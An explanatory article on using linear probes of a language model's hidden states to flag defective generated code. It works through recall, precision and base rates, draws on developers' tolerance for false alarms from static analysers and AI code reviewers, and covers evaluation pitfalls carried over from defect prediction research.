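# Using a model's internal recognition of code defects to oversee the code it generates

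## What the check reads and what it could add

Large language models write a growing share of new software, and some of that code is wrong. People usually look for the mistakes in the finished code by reading it, testing it, or scanning it with other programs. Newer research examines the numbers a model computes internally while it writes or reads a program. In experiments with small models, a simple classifier applied to those numbers separates correct programs from incorrect ones better than chance. The practical question is whether such a classifier is accurate enough to help people oversee code they have no time to read closely.

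Take a small case. A programmer asks for the sum of the odd numbers that sit at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero, and a model answers with this:

```python
def sum_odd_at_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

The code runs and reads naturally, but the loop starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so it skips every even position. For the list 3, 4, 5, 9, the function returns 9 instead of 8. Starting the loop at 0 fixes it. A test that uses only lists without odd numbers would miss the fault, because both versions return 0.

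The function is a simplified version of an example from Ribeiro and Devanbu's *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (2025). They gave the faulty program and a correct one to CodeLlama 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. The model assigned the faulty program a higher probability, and its stated confidence did not favour the correct one either. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues recount in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) that a score computed from the model's internal numbers did rank the correct program first.

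### From tokens to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks such as `for` or `range`. It writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, picking one and appending it. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state or activations at that layer. CodeLlama 7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The numbers are unlabeled, but a hidden state draws on all the tokens before it, so the one at the end of `return total` can carry information about the whole function, including, perhaps, that the loop starts in the wrong place.

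A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. The linear kind only weighs and adds:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in h by its matching weight and adds up the products. With three numbers instead of 4,096, a hidden state of (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and weights of (0.4, −0.5, 0.3) give 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4. If b is −1.0, the score is 0.4. If a positive score means "probably defective", the probe flags this program. To find the weights, the probe's designer collects hidden states for many programs, labels each program as defective or not by running its tests, and looks for weights that separate the two groups. This doesn't change the language model. Several methods exist for finding the weights and for choosing which layer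 and token to read, and the choice affects accuracy a good deal.

Ribeiro and Devanbu's version leaves out b and sets no cut-off. It only ranks candidate programs for the same task, which is easier than judging a single program because anything the candidates share, such as the task's difficulty, doesn't affect their ranking. Someone overseeing generated code often has only one program to judge, and so needs a cut-off that works across tasks.

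The method is attractive because it adds almost no computation. The model already computes hidden states as it writes code, and the check adds only one weighted sum. With tests, someone has to write them and provide somewhere to run them.

### Defects, alarms and how to count them

A defect is any fault in code. The loop above is a bug, a defect that makes the program do something other than what the programmer intended, and a failing test can show it. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could exploit. For example, a login function that pastes user input straight into a database query may pass all its author's tests and still let a stranger read the database by typing query language into the name field. This type of weakness is called SQL injection, and its CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number is CWE-89. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a single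 disclosed vulnerability in a particular product, such as CVE-2021-44228 in the Log4j logging library. The difference between bugs and vulnerabilities matters when training a probe because test suites can label thousands of bugs, but ordinary test suites reveal little about security, so labels for vulnerabilities have to come from elsewhere.

Suppose now that a probe examines 1,000 functions, 100 of them defective, with these results (the figures are invented):

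| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the examined code that is defective, is 10%. Recall is the share of defective functions that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of *sound* functions that raise an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real defect, here 80 of 170, or 47%. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. This probe has a false positive rate of only 10%, but more than half of its alarms are false.

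Precision also depends on the base rate of defects. If only 20 of the 1,000 functions were defective and the probe kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, and precision would fall to 14%. This matters more than it may seem from the table because developers have limited patience for false alarms.

Many probing studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective item scores as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on the hidden states of open-weight models and reached 0.90 in the best setting on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. In about one pair out of ten, then, the sound program scored as riskier than the defective one. AUROC involves no cut-off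 and does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but insufficient on its own for working out how many alarms would be false in a given codebase.

### Three claims inside the word "recognition"

"Recognised" could mean three different things in the sentence "CodeLlama recognised the bug in the loop", and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that the defect can be decoded, meaning that a probe separates defective from sound code it was not trained on. Ribeiro and Devanbu's results support this. They tested four models of seven to eight billion parameters on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that call outside libraries. When they fitted the score on other tasks from the same collection, it picked the correct program out of four in 50 to 56% of tasks, against 27.5% for random choice. But a probe will use anything that differs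 between the two groups. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the programs in the odd-positions example differ in more than the fault. One is a loop with a running total, the other is a one-line expression, and their variable names differ. Across the whole test, the correct program was always the benchmark's own solution and the wrong ones all came from language models, so a probe that had only learned to recognize the benchmark's style would also have done well.

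A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the information when it writes. Even a perfectly accurate probe can't establish this, because a hidden state can carry a fact that has no effect on the next token. Researchers have to intervene to test the claim. They can add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model is writing, a technique called steering, and check whether the code changes as they predicted.

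On BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and Devanbu's probe score beat the better of two kinds of stated confidence by 13 to 29 percentage points. This gap is weak evidence that the model could report defects but does not, because a badly worded question could also produce it, and their own figures give some reason to suspect one. They asked the model for its confidence both on a seven-step scale and as a plain true or false. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Mistral 7B picked the right program in 40.6% of tasks with the scale and 15.3% with true or false, while random choice would have managed 30.6%. The format of the question therefore changed accuracy by about 25 points, which is similar in size to the gap between the probe and the stated confidence. Better evidence would be a prompt, or a little extra training, that gets the same model to report the defects.

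A probe that can decode defects from the model's activations is enough to raise alarms. Steering the model away from defects also requires that the direction the probe reads affects what the model writes. If the model would report a defect when asked, asking is simpler than probing and also yields an explanation, so a probe would be worth adding only if it used less compute than asking or caught different defects.

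### Whose hidden states, and when

The hidden states can come from the generator, the model that writes the code, or from a reviewer, a model that reads finished code, whether its own or another's. Klassert collected hidden states during writing. Ribeiro and Devanbu used their models as reviewers throughout, even when each model ranked its own work. In that test, the model wrote ten attempts at a task, then read each finished attempt again with a prompt about correctness. All the candidates came from the same model, so differences in style between authors could no longer reveal which code was correct, and the gain looks more modest. On HumanEval, Mistral 7B's top-ranked attempt passed the tests in 41.3% of tasks, against 38.0% for an attempt picked at random. Few of the differences between ranking methods in this part of the study were statistically significant.

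What the check can detect also depends on when it reads the hidden state. Before the model writes any code, the hidden state at the end of the request can reflect only the task and how likely the model is to succeed at it. A high risk score at that point could send the task to a stronger model or a person before a failed attempt. A reading during generation, such as just after `range(1,`, could interrupt the model in the middle of the function, but it might stop code that a later line would have corrected. Once the function is complete, the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole function.

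A score for the whole program doesn't show a developer where the fault is, so Klassert also ranked individual lines by risk. Among programs already known to be wrong, the fault was in the three highest-ranked lines 81% of the time in the best setting. Predicting faults line by line was much harder when correct programs were included.

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights. The companies behind the strongest models keep the weights private and give customers only the output, so only those companies can take readings before and during code generation. A customer, an auditor or an open-source maintainer can still run an open-weight reviewer model over finished code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

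The remaining option is to have a weaker model read a stronger model's code. The BigCodeBench test hints that this can work, because the wrong programs came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all more capable than the models that read them. But the worry about house style applies to this test, and today's generators are far stronger than those three.

### How much code, and who reads it

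Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

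Companies that develop AI are not typical employers of programmers, and no one has measured the share of code that AI generates across the whole industry. The closest estimate comes from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. Its 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

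These percentages are less precise than they look. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution or give a figure for how much of the code reaches users without human edits. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a related point about an earlier version of the claim, that the answer depends on whether one counts code such as scripts that somebody runs once and throws away.

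For oversight, the volume of code may matter more than the share. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the prospectus, the average contribution per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of the reviewing load because reviewers have to read unnecessary lines too.

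Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. AI already does some of the reviewing. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani cites figures from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, that more than one in five reviews on the platform involve an AI agent. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective check, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

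A probe would therefore join a process that already includes a capable reader of text. It would need to find bugs like the remaining two thirds of those, and results on short benchmark functions with models of seven or eight billion parameters do not show whether it could. It would also need to raise few false alarms, because the people who check them are already short of time.

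## How accurate the check must be before developers use it

For decades, programmers have used static analysers, which look for defects in code without running it, and have ignored many of their alarms. A probe would find defects differently, but developers would still have to decide whether each alarm is worth stopping for. Experience with static analysers is therefore the best guide to how many false alarms a team will accept, and that number can be used to calculate the minimum accuracy the probe needs.

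Studies of these tools often use "false positive rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision.

### How many false alarms developers accept

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, of whom 16 worked at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including false alarms and the number of warnings, and 17 complained that the tools were hard to configure. Nineteen said that warnings often didn't explain what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do instead. Some thought false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better.

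These interviews don't establish how accurate a check must be, and they leave out people who had never tried such a tool. But the complaint that 19 of the 20 interviewees shared is a problem for a probe, because its alarm is only a number above a cut-off, with no explanation.

In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked Microsoft developers for the largest share of false results they would tolerate. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen developers and received 375 responses. Ninety percent of respondents would accept 5% false results, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for no more than 15 to 20%. That is generous, since a tool with 20% false results would exceed the limit of about three quarters of respondents.

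However, the error rates developers say they would tolerate may not explain why they stop using an analyser. Only 9% of the respondents had used one and then stopped, mainly because their team no longer required it, they had moved to another team or company, or they could find no tool that suited their needs. Asked to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed defects, respondents split almost evenly, 49.3% to 50.7%. And 55% were more willing to accept false alarms that are easy to recognise than false alarms in critical code, so the effort of dismissing an alarm matters as well as the number of alarms. A probe's alarms also take a lot of effort to dismiss, because the developer has to reread the whole function without knowing what to look for.

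Coverity, which sells a static analyser, found from experience with customers that problems start easily once more than 30% of alarms are false. People begin to ignore the tool, and real defects get lost among the false ones. Users then dismiss correct but complicated reports as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for fewer than 20% of alarms to be false in its established checks. If the first three or so alarms were false, people tended to dismiss the tool altogether. Customers also expected the same results from one version to the next, so Coverity tried to keep changes in the set of reported defects below 5% per release. Keeping results this stable would be difficult with a probe, because its weights fit one model's hidden states and a new model needs a new probe.

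All this is a vendor's experience rather than a measurement, and there are exceptions. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, observed that some developer communities had come to accept many false alarms, at least in some domains. In security, Facebook tolerates more false alarms about defects that could expose its users' data than about ordinary crashes, and sends some of those alarms to security engineers instead of the code's author.

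### Alarms that lead to no action

In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers took part in a week devoted to warnings from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. Many of the warnings were correct but concerned bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix.

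Google therefore counts *effective* false positives, meaning alarms on which the developer takes no action, whether or not they are technically right. One of its checks warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a formatting function. About once a week, someone reported the warning as a mistake, but it was right every time, because the function supported only the placeholder `%s` and the programmer had used others. The reports stopped when the team explained this in the message. Conversely, if a warning is wrong but the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it improves the code, Google doesn't count it as a false positive.

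Google allows fewer effective false positives from more disruptive checks. A check that stops a program from compiling must have none, while one that comments during code review must keep them below 10%.

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, described in 2015 how Google enforces the second limit. Tricorder is the platform that posts the results of static analysers as comments in code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and authors can apply a suggested fix. From these clicks Google computes a score for each analyser:

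not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

Google puts an analyser on probation when its rate of "Not useful" clicks reaches 10%, and may switch it off above 25%. In 2014 the rate across Tricorder was around 5%. This rate makes an analyser look better than the share of effective false positives would, because it leaves out developers who silently ignore a comment. On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, most of which it did not display because they were on unchanged lines. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" 716 times a day, and developers clicked "Not useful" 48 times. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure and treat them mainly as a sign of annoyance.

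To get onto the platform, an analyser must be accurate, and its warnings must also be easy to understand and come with a clear way to fix the problem. Sadowski and colleagues cite location-based fault prediction, which marks places in a codebase as likely to contain bugs, as failing this second requirement. A probe that scores whole functions would fail it for the same reason, even if its scores were accurate.

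The 10% limit on effective false positives is harder for a probe to meet than for a static analyser. A static analyser's wrong warning can still lead to tidier code if it suggests a change, whereas a wrong risk score gives the developer nothing to act on. Nearly every false alarm from a probe would therefore be an effective false positive, as would any true alarm that the developer couldn't understand. To meet the limit, the probe's precision would have to be at least 90%, and probably higher.

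### When the alarm arrives

Facebook first ran its static analyser, Infer, once a night over its whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers acted on almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of what it reported. The analysis and the share of false alarms, which the team believed to be under 20%, were the same in both cases.

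Facebook's developers offered two explanations. A report about old code makes people stop their current work and recall that code, while a comment in code review reaches them when they are already thinking about it. A nightly report may also go to someone who has nothing to do with the problem. Google's experience suggests a third explanation, that testing and review have usually caught the important bugs by the time code is in the codebase. In a survey described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, developers considered 74% of the issues that stopped a program from compiling to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Facebook's comparison was confounded by this difference, since its nightly reports concerned code that already worked well enough to use.

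A probe has the advantage of scoring a function as soon as it is complete, before anyone has moved on to other work. But a warning can also come too soon. Google found that some tools showed results while developers were still experimenting in the editor.

### How often developers act on comments from AI reviewers

More recent evidence comes from language models that review code, whose comments need developers' attention just as a probe's alarms would. Published figures for how often developers act on these comments range from 17% to 84%, partly because studies define "acting" differently.

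*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub. People on the projects marked the discussion threads as resolved for 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. At the manufacturer Beko, developers accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). After Beko introduced the reviewer, the average time to close a pull request (a proposed change) rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it fell by half on one project.

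*iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports the highest figures, for a tool that looks only for security problems. In a one-week trial on one production line, engineers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. The tool it replaced had acceptance rates of about 49% and 39%. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports a resolution rate of about 40% for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written best practices.

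*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, which was whether the code a reviewer suggested ended up in the codebase. Across 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

A closed review thread is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should accept only positive quantities but accepts −3. After the programmer adds a check for negative numbers, the function rejects the reviewer's example of −3 but still accepts zero. Alenezi also tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. In simulated histories of small programs, the rule marked the problem as resolved in nearly three quarters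 of the cases where it remained. The simulation shows how such a rule can fail, but not how often it fails in real projects.

A comment left unresolved may also have been correct. Of 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, 114 ended with the developer accepting the comment. In 112 the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the reviewer was wrong. All 470 included a reply from a developer, but only about 7% of unresolved comments received one. The tools also commented on different topics. Functional defects made up about 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex but only 18% of those from Copilot, which often commented on documentation or suggested other ways to write the code. Cursor and Codex are therefore the better comparison for a probe, and developers resolved fewer of their comments than of Copilot's.

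On all these measures, developers act on less than 90% of what AI reviewers tell them, yet many projects keep the reviewers. Developers may have become more tolerant, or these comments may be easier to deal with than older warnings. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 review tools and found that comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short and included code snippets, or if a developer had asked for them. In the data of Cynthia and colleagues, a ready-made code change was the strongest predictor that someone would resolve a comment. Developers also adapt the reviewers to their projects. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 55% reported giving them instructions specific to a repository or team. A probe score alone has none of these advantages.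 Christakis and Bird also found that the team often decides whether to use an analyser, so continued use doesn't prove that individual developers are content.

Coding agents also interrupt their users when they stop to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of such agents, nearly all experienced programmers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

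Shukla and colleagues then built an agent that learns when to ask for approval. In a small test with a simulated cautious user, it proposed 11 edits and stopped for approval six times. Another model judged that four of the 11 edits needed approval, and the agent had stopped for all four. Claude Code, the comparison agent, stopped twice, both times when approval was needed, and missed the other two. Shukla and colleagues prefer their agent's behaviour because an unnecessary stop takes about two seconds, while a missed one lets an unreviewed change through. A third of their agent's stops were unnecessary, and an analyser with that rate of false alarms would risk removal at Google. But approving an edit takes much less effort than working out whether a flagged function contains a bug.

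### From tolerance to a target

Google's limit is a sensible starting point for a probe that comments during code review. Good static analysers appear able to meet it. Sonar, which sells a static analyser, says users rejected as false only 3.2% of the 137 million issues they gave feedback on in 2025, though those issues may not be representative.

How accurate a probe must be to reach 90% precision depends on how common defects are. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, now in the sense of the share of sound code that raises an alarm. Among N changes, N × b are defective and the probe catches N × b × r of them. The other N × (1 − b) are sound, and N × (1 − b) × f of these raise a false alarm. This gives:

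precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

N cancels out. Rearranging gives the ratio that the probe has to achieve:

r / f = precision / (1 − precision) × (1 − b) / b

At 90% precision there are nine true alarms for each false one, so the first factor is 9. At a base rate of 10% there are nine sound changes for each defective one, so the second factor is also 9. Recall must therefore be 81 times the false positive rate. Even if the probe catches every defect (100% recall), its false positive rate can't exceed 1/81, or about 1.2%.

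The table gives the required ratio of recall to false positive rate for other targets and base rates.

| Precision | Where the target comes from | 2% defective | 10% defective | 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% of surveyed Microsoft developers accept it | 931 | 171 | 44 |
| 90% | Google's limit for code review | 441 | 81 | 21 |
| 85% | 47% of surveyed Microsoft developers accept it | 278 | 51 | 13 |
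| 80% | 24% of surveyed Microsoft developers accept it | 196 | 36 | 9 |
| 70% | Coverity's customers start to lose trust | 114 | 21 | 5 |

The base rate affects the required ratio more than the precision target does. Lowering the target from 90% to 80% cuts the ratio by a little more than half, but lowering the base rate from 10% to 2% makes it more than five times as large. This is another reason to run the check early. After tests and other tools have removed the easy defects, fewer defects remain among the same number of sound changes, so a larger share of the alarms will be false.

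A false positive rate near 1% is hard to achieve. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six language models judged whether programs were correct. When prompted only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the incorrect programs but rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. If 10% of programs were defective, these rates would produce 99 true alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 programs, a precision of 51%. Some of the rejections counted as false positives may have been right, because the benchmark's labels contained errors. The false positive rate was 3.7% on another set of verdicts on correct programs, which is still three times the ceiling.

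Developers ask for explanations and suggested fixes, and act more often on comments that contain them, but the same experiment suggests that requesting them makes alarms less accurate. The six models rejected 16.0% of the correct programs when prompted for explanations and fixes as well as a verdict, compared with 10.6% when prompted for a verdict alone.

### An example with 1,000 changes

Suppose a probe examines 1,000 code changes, 100 of them defective, and its designer sets the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of the 900 sound changes. That makes 9 false alarms. To reach 90% precision, it must also flag 81 of the 100 defective changes.

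Studies that report only AUROC don't reveal how many it would catch. Estimating this requires an assumption about how the scores spread out. A common one is that the scores of sound and defective changes both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same width, and that the defective curve sits further to the right. If d is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, then

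AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall at a 1% false positive rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

The best result in Klassert's experiments was an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of sound and defective changes follow bell curves of equal width, the average defective change scores 1.81 standard deviations above the average sound one. A cut-off that only 1% of sound changes exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above the sound average, and so 0.52 above the defective average. About 30% of defective changes score above this cut-off.

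The next table adds two weaker probes and two other base rates, all with a false positive rate of 1%.

| AUROC | Defects caught | Precision, 2% defective | Precision, 10% defective | Precision, 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4% | 7% | 29% | 62% |
| 0.83 | 16% | 25% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 38% | 77% | 93% |

At a base rate of 10%, the three probes raise about 4, 16 and 30 true alarms alongside the 9 false ones. None reaches 90% precision, which at this cut-off would require catching 81 of the 100 defects and an AUROC of about 0.99. The best probe would be precise enough for Coverity's customers but not for Google, and it would miss 70 defects. With the weakest probe, the chance that the first three alarms are all false is about 36%, if alarms are independent.

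When only 20 of the 1,000 changes are defective, even the best probe raises about 6 true alarms and 10 false ones. When 300 are defective, it meets Google's limit. The probe could therefore be accurate enough for a weak model's first drafts but not for code that has already passed its tests.

A stricter cut-off can raise precision at the expense of recall. With an AUROC of 0.90 and a base rate of 10%, the designer could reach 90% precision by lowering the false positive rate to about 0.16%, but the probe would then catch only 13 of the 100 defects. With an AUROC of 0.83, it would catch about one at the same precision. A check that finds 13% of defects and is usually right when it flags code might still be worth having, since it takes little compute to run. It could not replace review, because unflagged code would be only slightly less likely than average to contain a defect.

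These estimates depend heavily on the assumed bell curves. Suppose instead that 80% of defective changes score higher than every sound one, while the other 20% get the same range of scores as sound code. AUROC is again 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 1% the probe catches 80 defects with almost 90% precision. Suppose next that 10% of sound changes, perhaps ones written in an unusual style, score higher than every defective change, and the rest score lower than every defective change. AUROC is still 0.90, but the probe catches nothing at the same false positive rate. To show that a probe is useful, a study should therefore report recall at a low false positive rate, measured on code with a realistic share of defects.

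### When a model receives the alarm

The limits so far arise because people have little time and lose trust. Increasingly, though, the first reader is a model. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company later began approving some changes automatically after AI review.

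The cut-off can be looser when the reviewer is a model, because a model won't start ignoring flags after a few false alarms. With a false positive rate of 10%, an AUROC of 0.90 and the same bell curves, the probe in the example would flag 160 of the 1,000 changes, 70 of them defective. That 44% precision would be far too low for a person, but a reviewer model would only have to look more closely at 16% of the changes, which contain 70% of the defects.

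False alarms still do harm if the model acts on them. Sonar warns that an agent told to fix a nonexistent problem may introduce a real bug or keep making pointless changes. Suppose an agent repairs a flagged defective change with probability g and breaks a flagged sound one with probability h. Acting on all 160 alarms removes 70 × g defects and adds 90 × h, so defects fall only if g is more than about 1.3 times h. With an AUROC of 0.65, the probe would flag 23 defective and 90 sound changes, and g would have to be almost four times h. A capable agent could plausibly achieve either ratio, especially if tests catch some of what it breaks. The number of false alarms a team can tolerate here depends on how often the agent damages sound code, which the team can measure before it lets the agent act.

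Alternatively, the second model can filter alarms before they reach a person. ByteDance's AI reviewer, described in *BitsAI-CR* (2025), works this way. One model checks code against 219 review rules, and another examines each reported problem to remove false alarms. More than 12,000 people use the system each week. With such a filter, the 90% target applies to the alarms that pass it, so the probe itself can be much less precise. How much less depends on whether the probe and the second model make different mistakes. If both flag the same unusual but sound code, those false alarms will get through.

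## How to test the check: lessons from defect prediction

A probe that meets Google's limit on benchmark programs may still fail on a team's own code. Researchers in defect prediction have faced this problem for decades. Their models rank the parts of a program by how likely each is to contain a bug, so that people can test or review the riskiest parts first. Models from the 1990s used measurements of a program's structure, and later ones added its history, such as how often a file had changed and how many bugs it had contained. A probe does the same job using a model's internal activations, so the testing mistakes that made defect predictors look better than they were can also make a probe look better than it is.

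Some predictors rank whole files. In 2011, Google ranked files by the number of bug fixes they had received, giving recent fixes more weight, and its code review system showed a warning on the highest-ranked files (*What's the problem?*, 2011). Other predictors rank individual changes, using facts such as the number of added lines and the developer's experience. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, which covers 11 projects, argues for ranking changes because developers can check them while they still remember the code.

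### Training on the future

In cross-validation, researchers divide their data at random into several parts and measure a predictor's accuracy on each part in turn after training it on the rest. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, point out that this may train a model on a release from 2010 and test it on one from 2009. If a researcher has one release each from 2008, 2009 and 2010 and uses each to predict the others, three of the six predictions predict an earlier release from a later one. The measured accuracy then relies on information that nobody would have had when the prediction was needed.

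Bangash and colleagues instead sorted the releases by date, trained on earlier ones and tested on later ones. They left a gap between the two, ideally as long as it takes to report and fix a bug, because code with an undiscovered bug counts as sound in the training data. All five methods they tested did better in some periods than in others, so accuracy in one period is a poor guide to accuracy on the next release.

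Late discovery is a bigger problem for vulnerabilities, which can stay hidden for years. Suppose a programmer wrote a flawed function in 2015 and someone disclosed the flaw in 2018. Anyone training a predictor in 2016 would have had to label the function sound, but a researcher assembling the data today will label it vulnerable. *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) measured how this difference in labels affects accuracy. According to Bangash and colleagues, predictors had looked ready for use, but their accuracy fell to an unacceptable level under realistic conditions.

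A random split can inflate accuracy even when no information comes from the future. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects and trained models to predict which new lines would later disappear, either with their whole file or in a large edit. Deleted lines are not defects, but the data have the same structure. The accuracy measure, concordance, is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order, and can be read like AUROC. Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only how they were divided between training and test:

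| Lines divided by | Concordance |
|---|---|
| File | 0.83 |
| Commit that added them | 0.75 |
| Date, training on the past | 0.72 |

The model used only information available when the line was written. However, lines from the same commit tend to have the same label, and splitting the data by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

Data for probes contain groups like this too. A model's ten attempts at one task have a lot in common, and a faulty function shares nearly all its text with its corrected version. If some members of a group are in the training data, the probe can do well on the others without learning anything about defects in general.

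Preparing the data can also leak information. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such tests, warns that if researchers fit a transformation to all the data, splitting the data afterwards can't undo the leak. For a probe, rescaling the hidden states is one such transformation. Choosing the layer carries a similar risk. If a researcher tries all 32 layers of CodeLlama 7B on the test data and reports the best, some of that layer's lead over the others will be due to luck.

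### Moving to another project

Predictors usually do better on the project they learned from than on others, as Bangash and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. In Gurov's data, lines disappeared 12.5 times as fast in a project near the top of the range as in one near the bottom, so a model can rank lines well overall just by identifying which project they come from. In one test period, a single project accounted for 37.5% of all deletions, and leaving it out cut concordance from about 0.68 to 0.60. When Gurov compared only lines from the same project, concordance for predicting removal averaged about 0.55 over five periods, barely better than guessing.

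A developer who uses a probe within one codebase needs it to distinguish that codebase's good functions from its bad ones, so a test that mixes many projects should also report accuracy within each. A vendor that sells one probe to many customers has to show that it works on projects that were not in its training data, but a team that trains a probe on its own past code can test it on its own later code.

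### Labels that point to the wrong code

To find the change that introduced a bug, researchers often take the lines that the fix altered and look up which earlier commit last touched them. Suppose someone repairs the odd-numbers function by changing `range(1,` to `range(0,`. If another programmer had renamed the variable `numbers` on that line after the bug was introduced, this method would wrongly identify the renaming as the source of the bug. And if a fix only adds a line, such as a missing check, there is no old line to look up.

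The changes labelled as bug fixes may also be mislabelled. Boyter (2015), in *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*, notes that some teams file new features as bug fixes, which makes code under active development look faulty. Tracing lines is error-prone too. Gurov's program, which matched moved and rewritten lines in five stages, recognised only about three quarters of real deletions.

Vulnerability datasets usually follow a cruder rule of labelling the old version of every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy nearby code in the same commit. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that 20 to 71% of the vulnerability labels in the datasets it examined were inaccurate. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25% of labels are correct in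 BigVul, a widely used collection, compared with 94% in SVEN, which was labelled by hand but has only 803 vulnerable functions. A probe trained on BigVul would mostly learn to recognise code that programmers change during security fixes.

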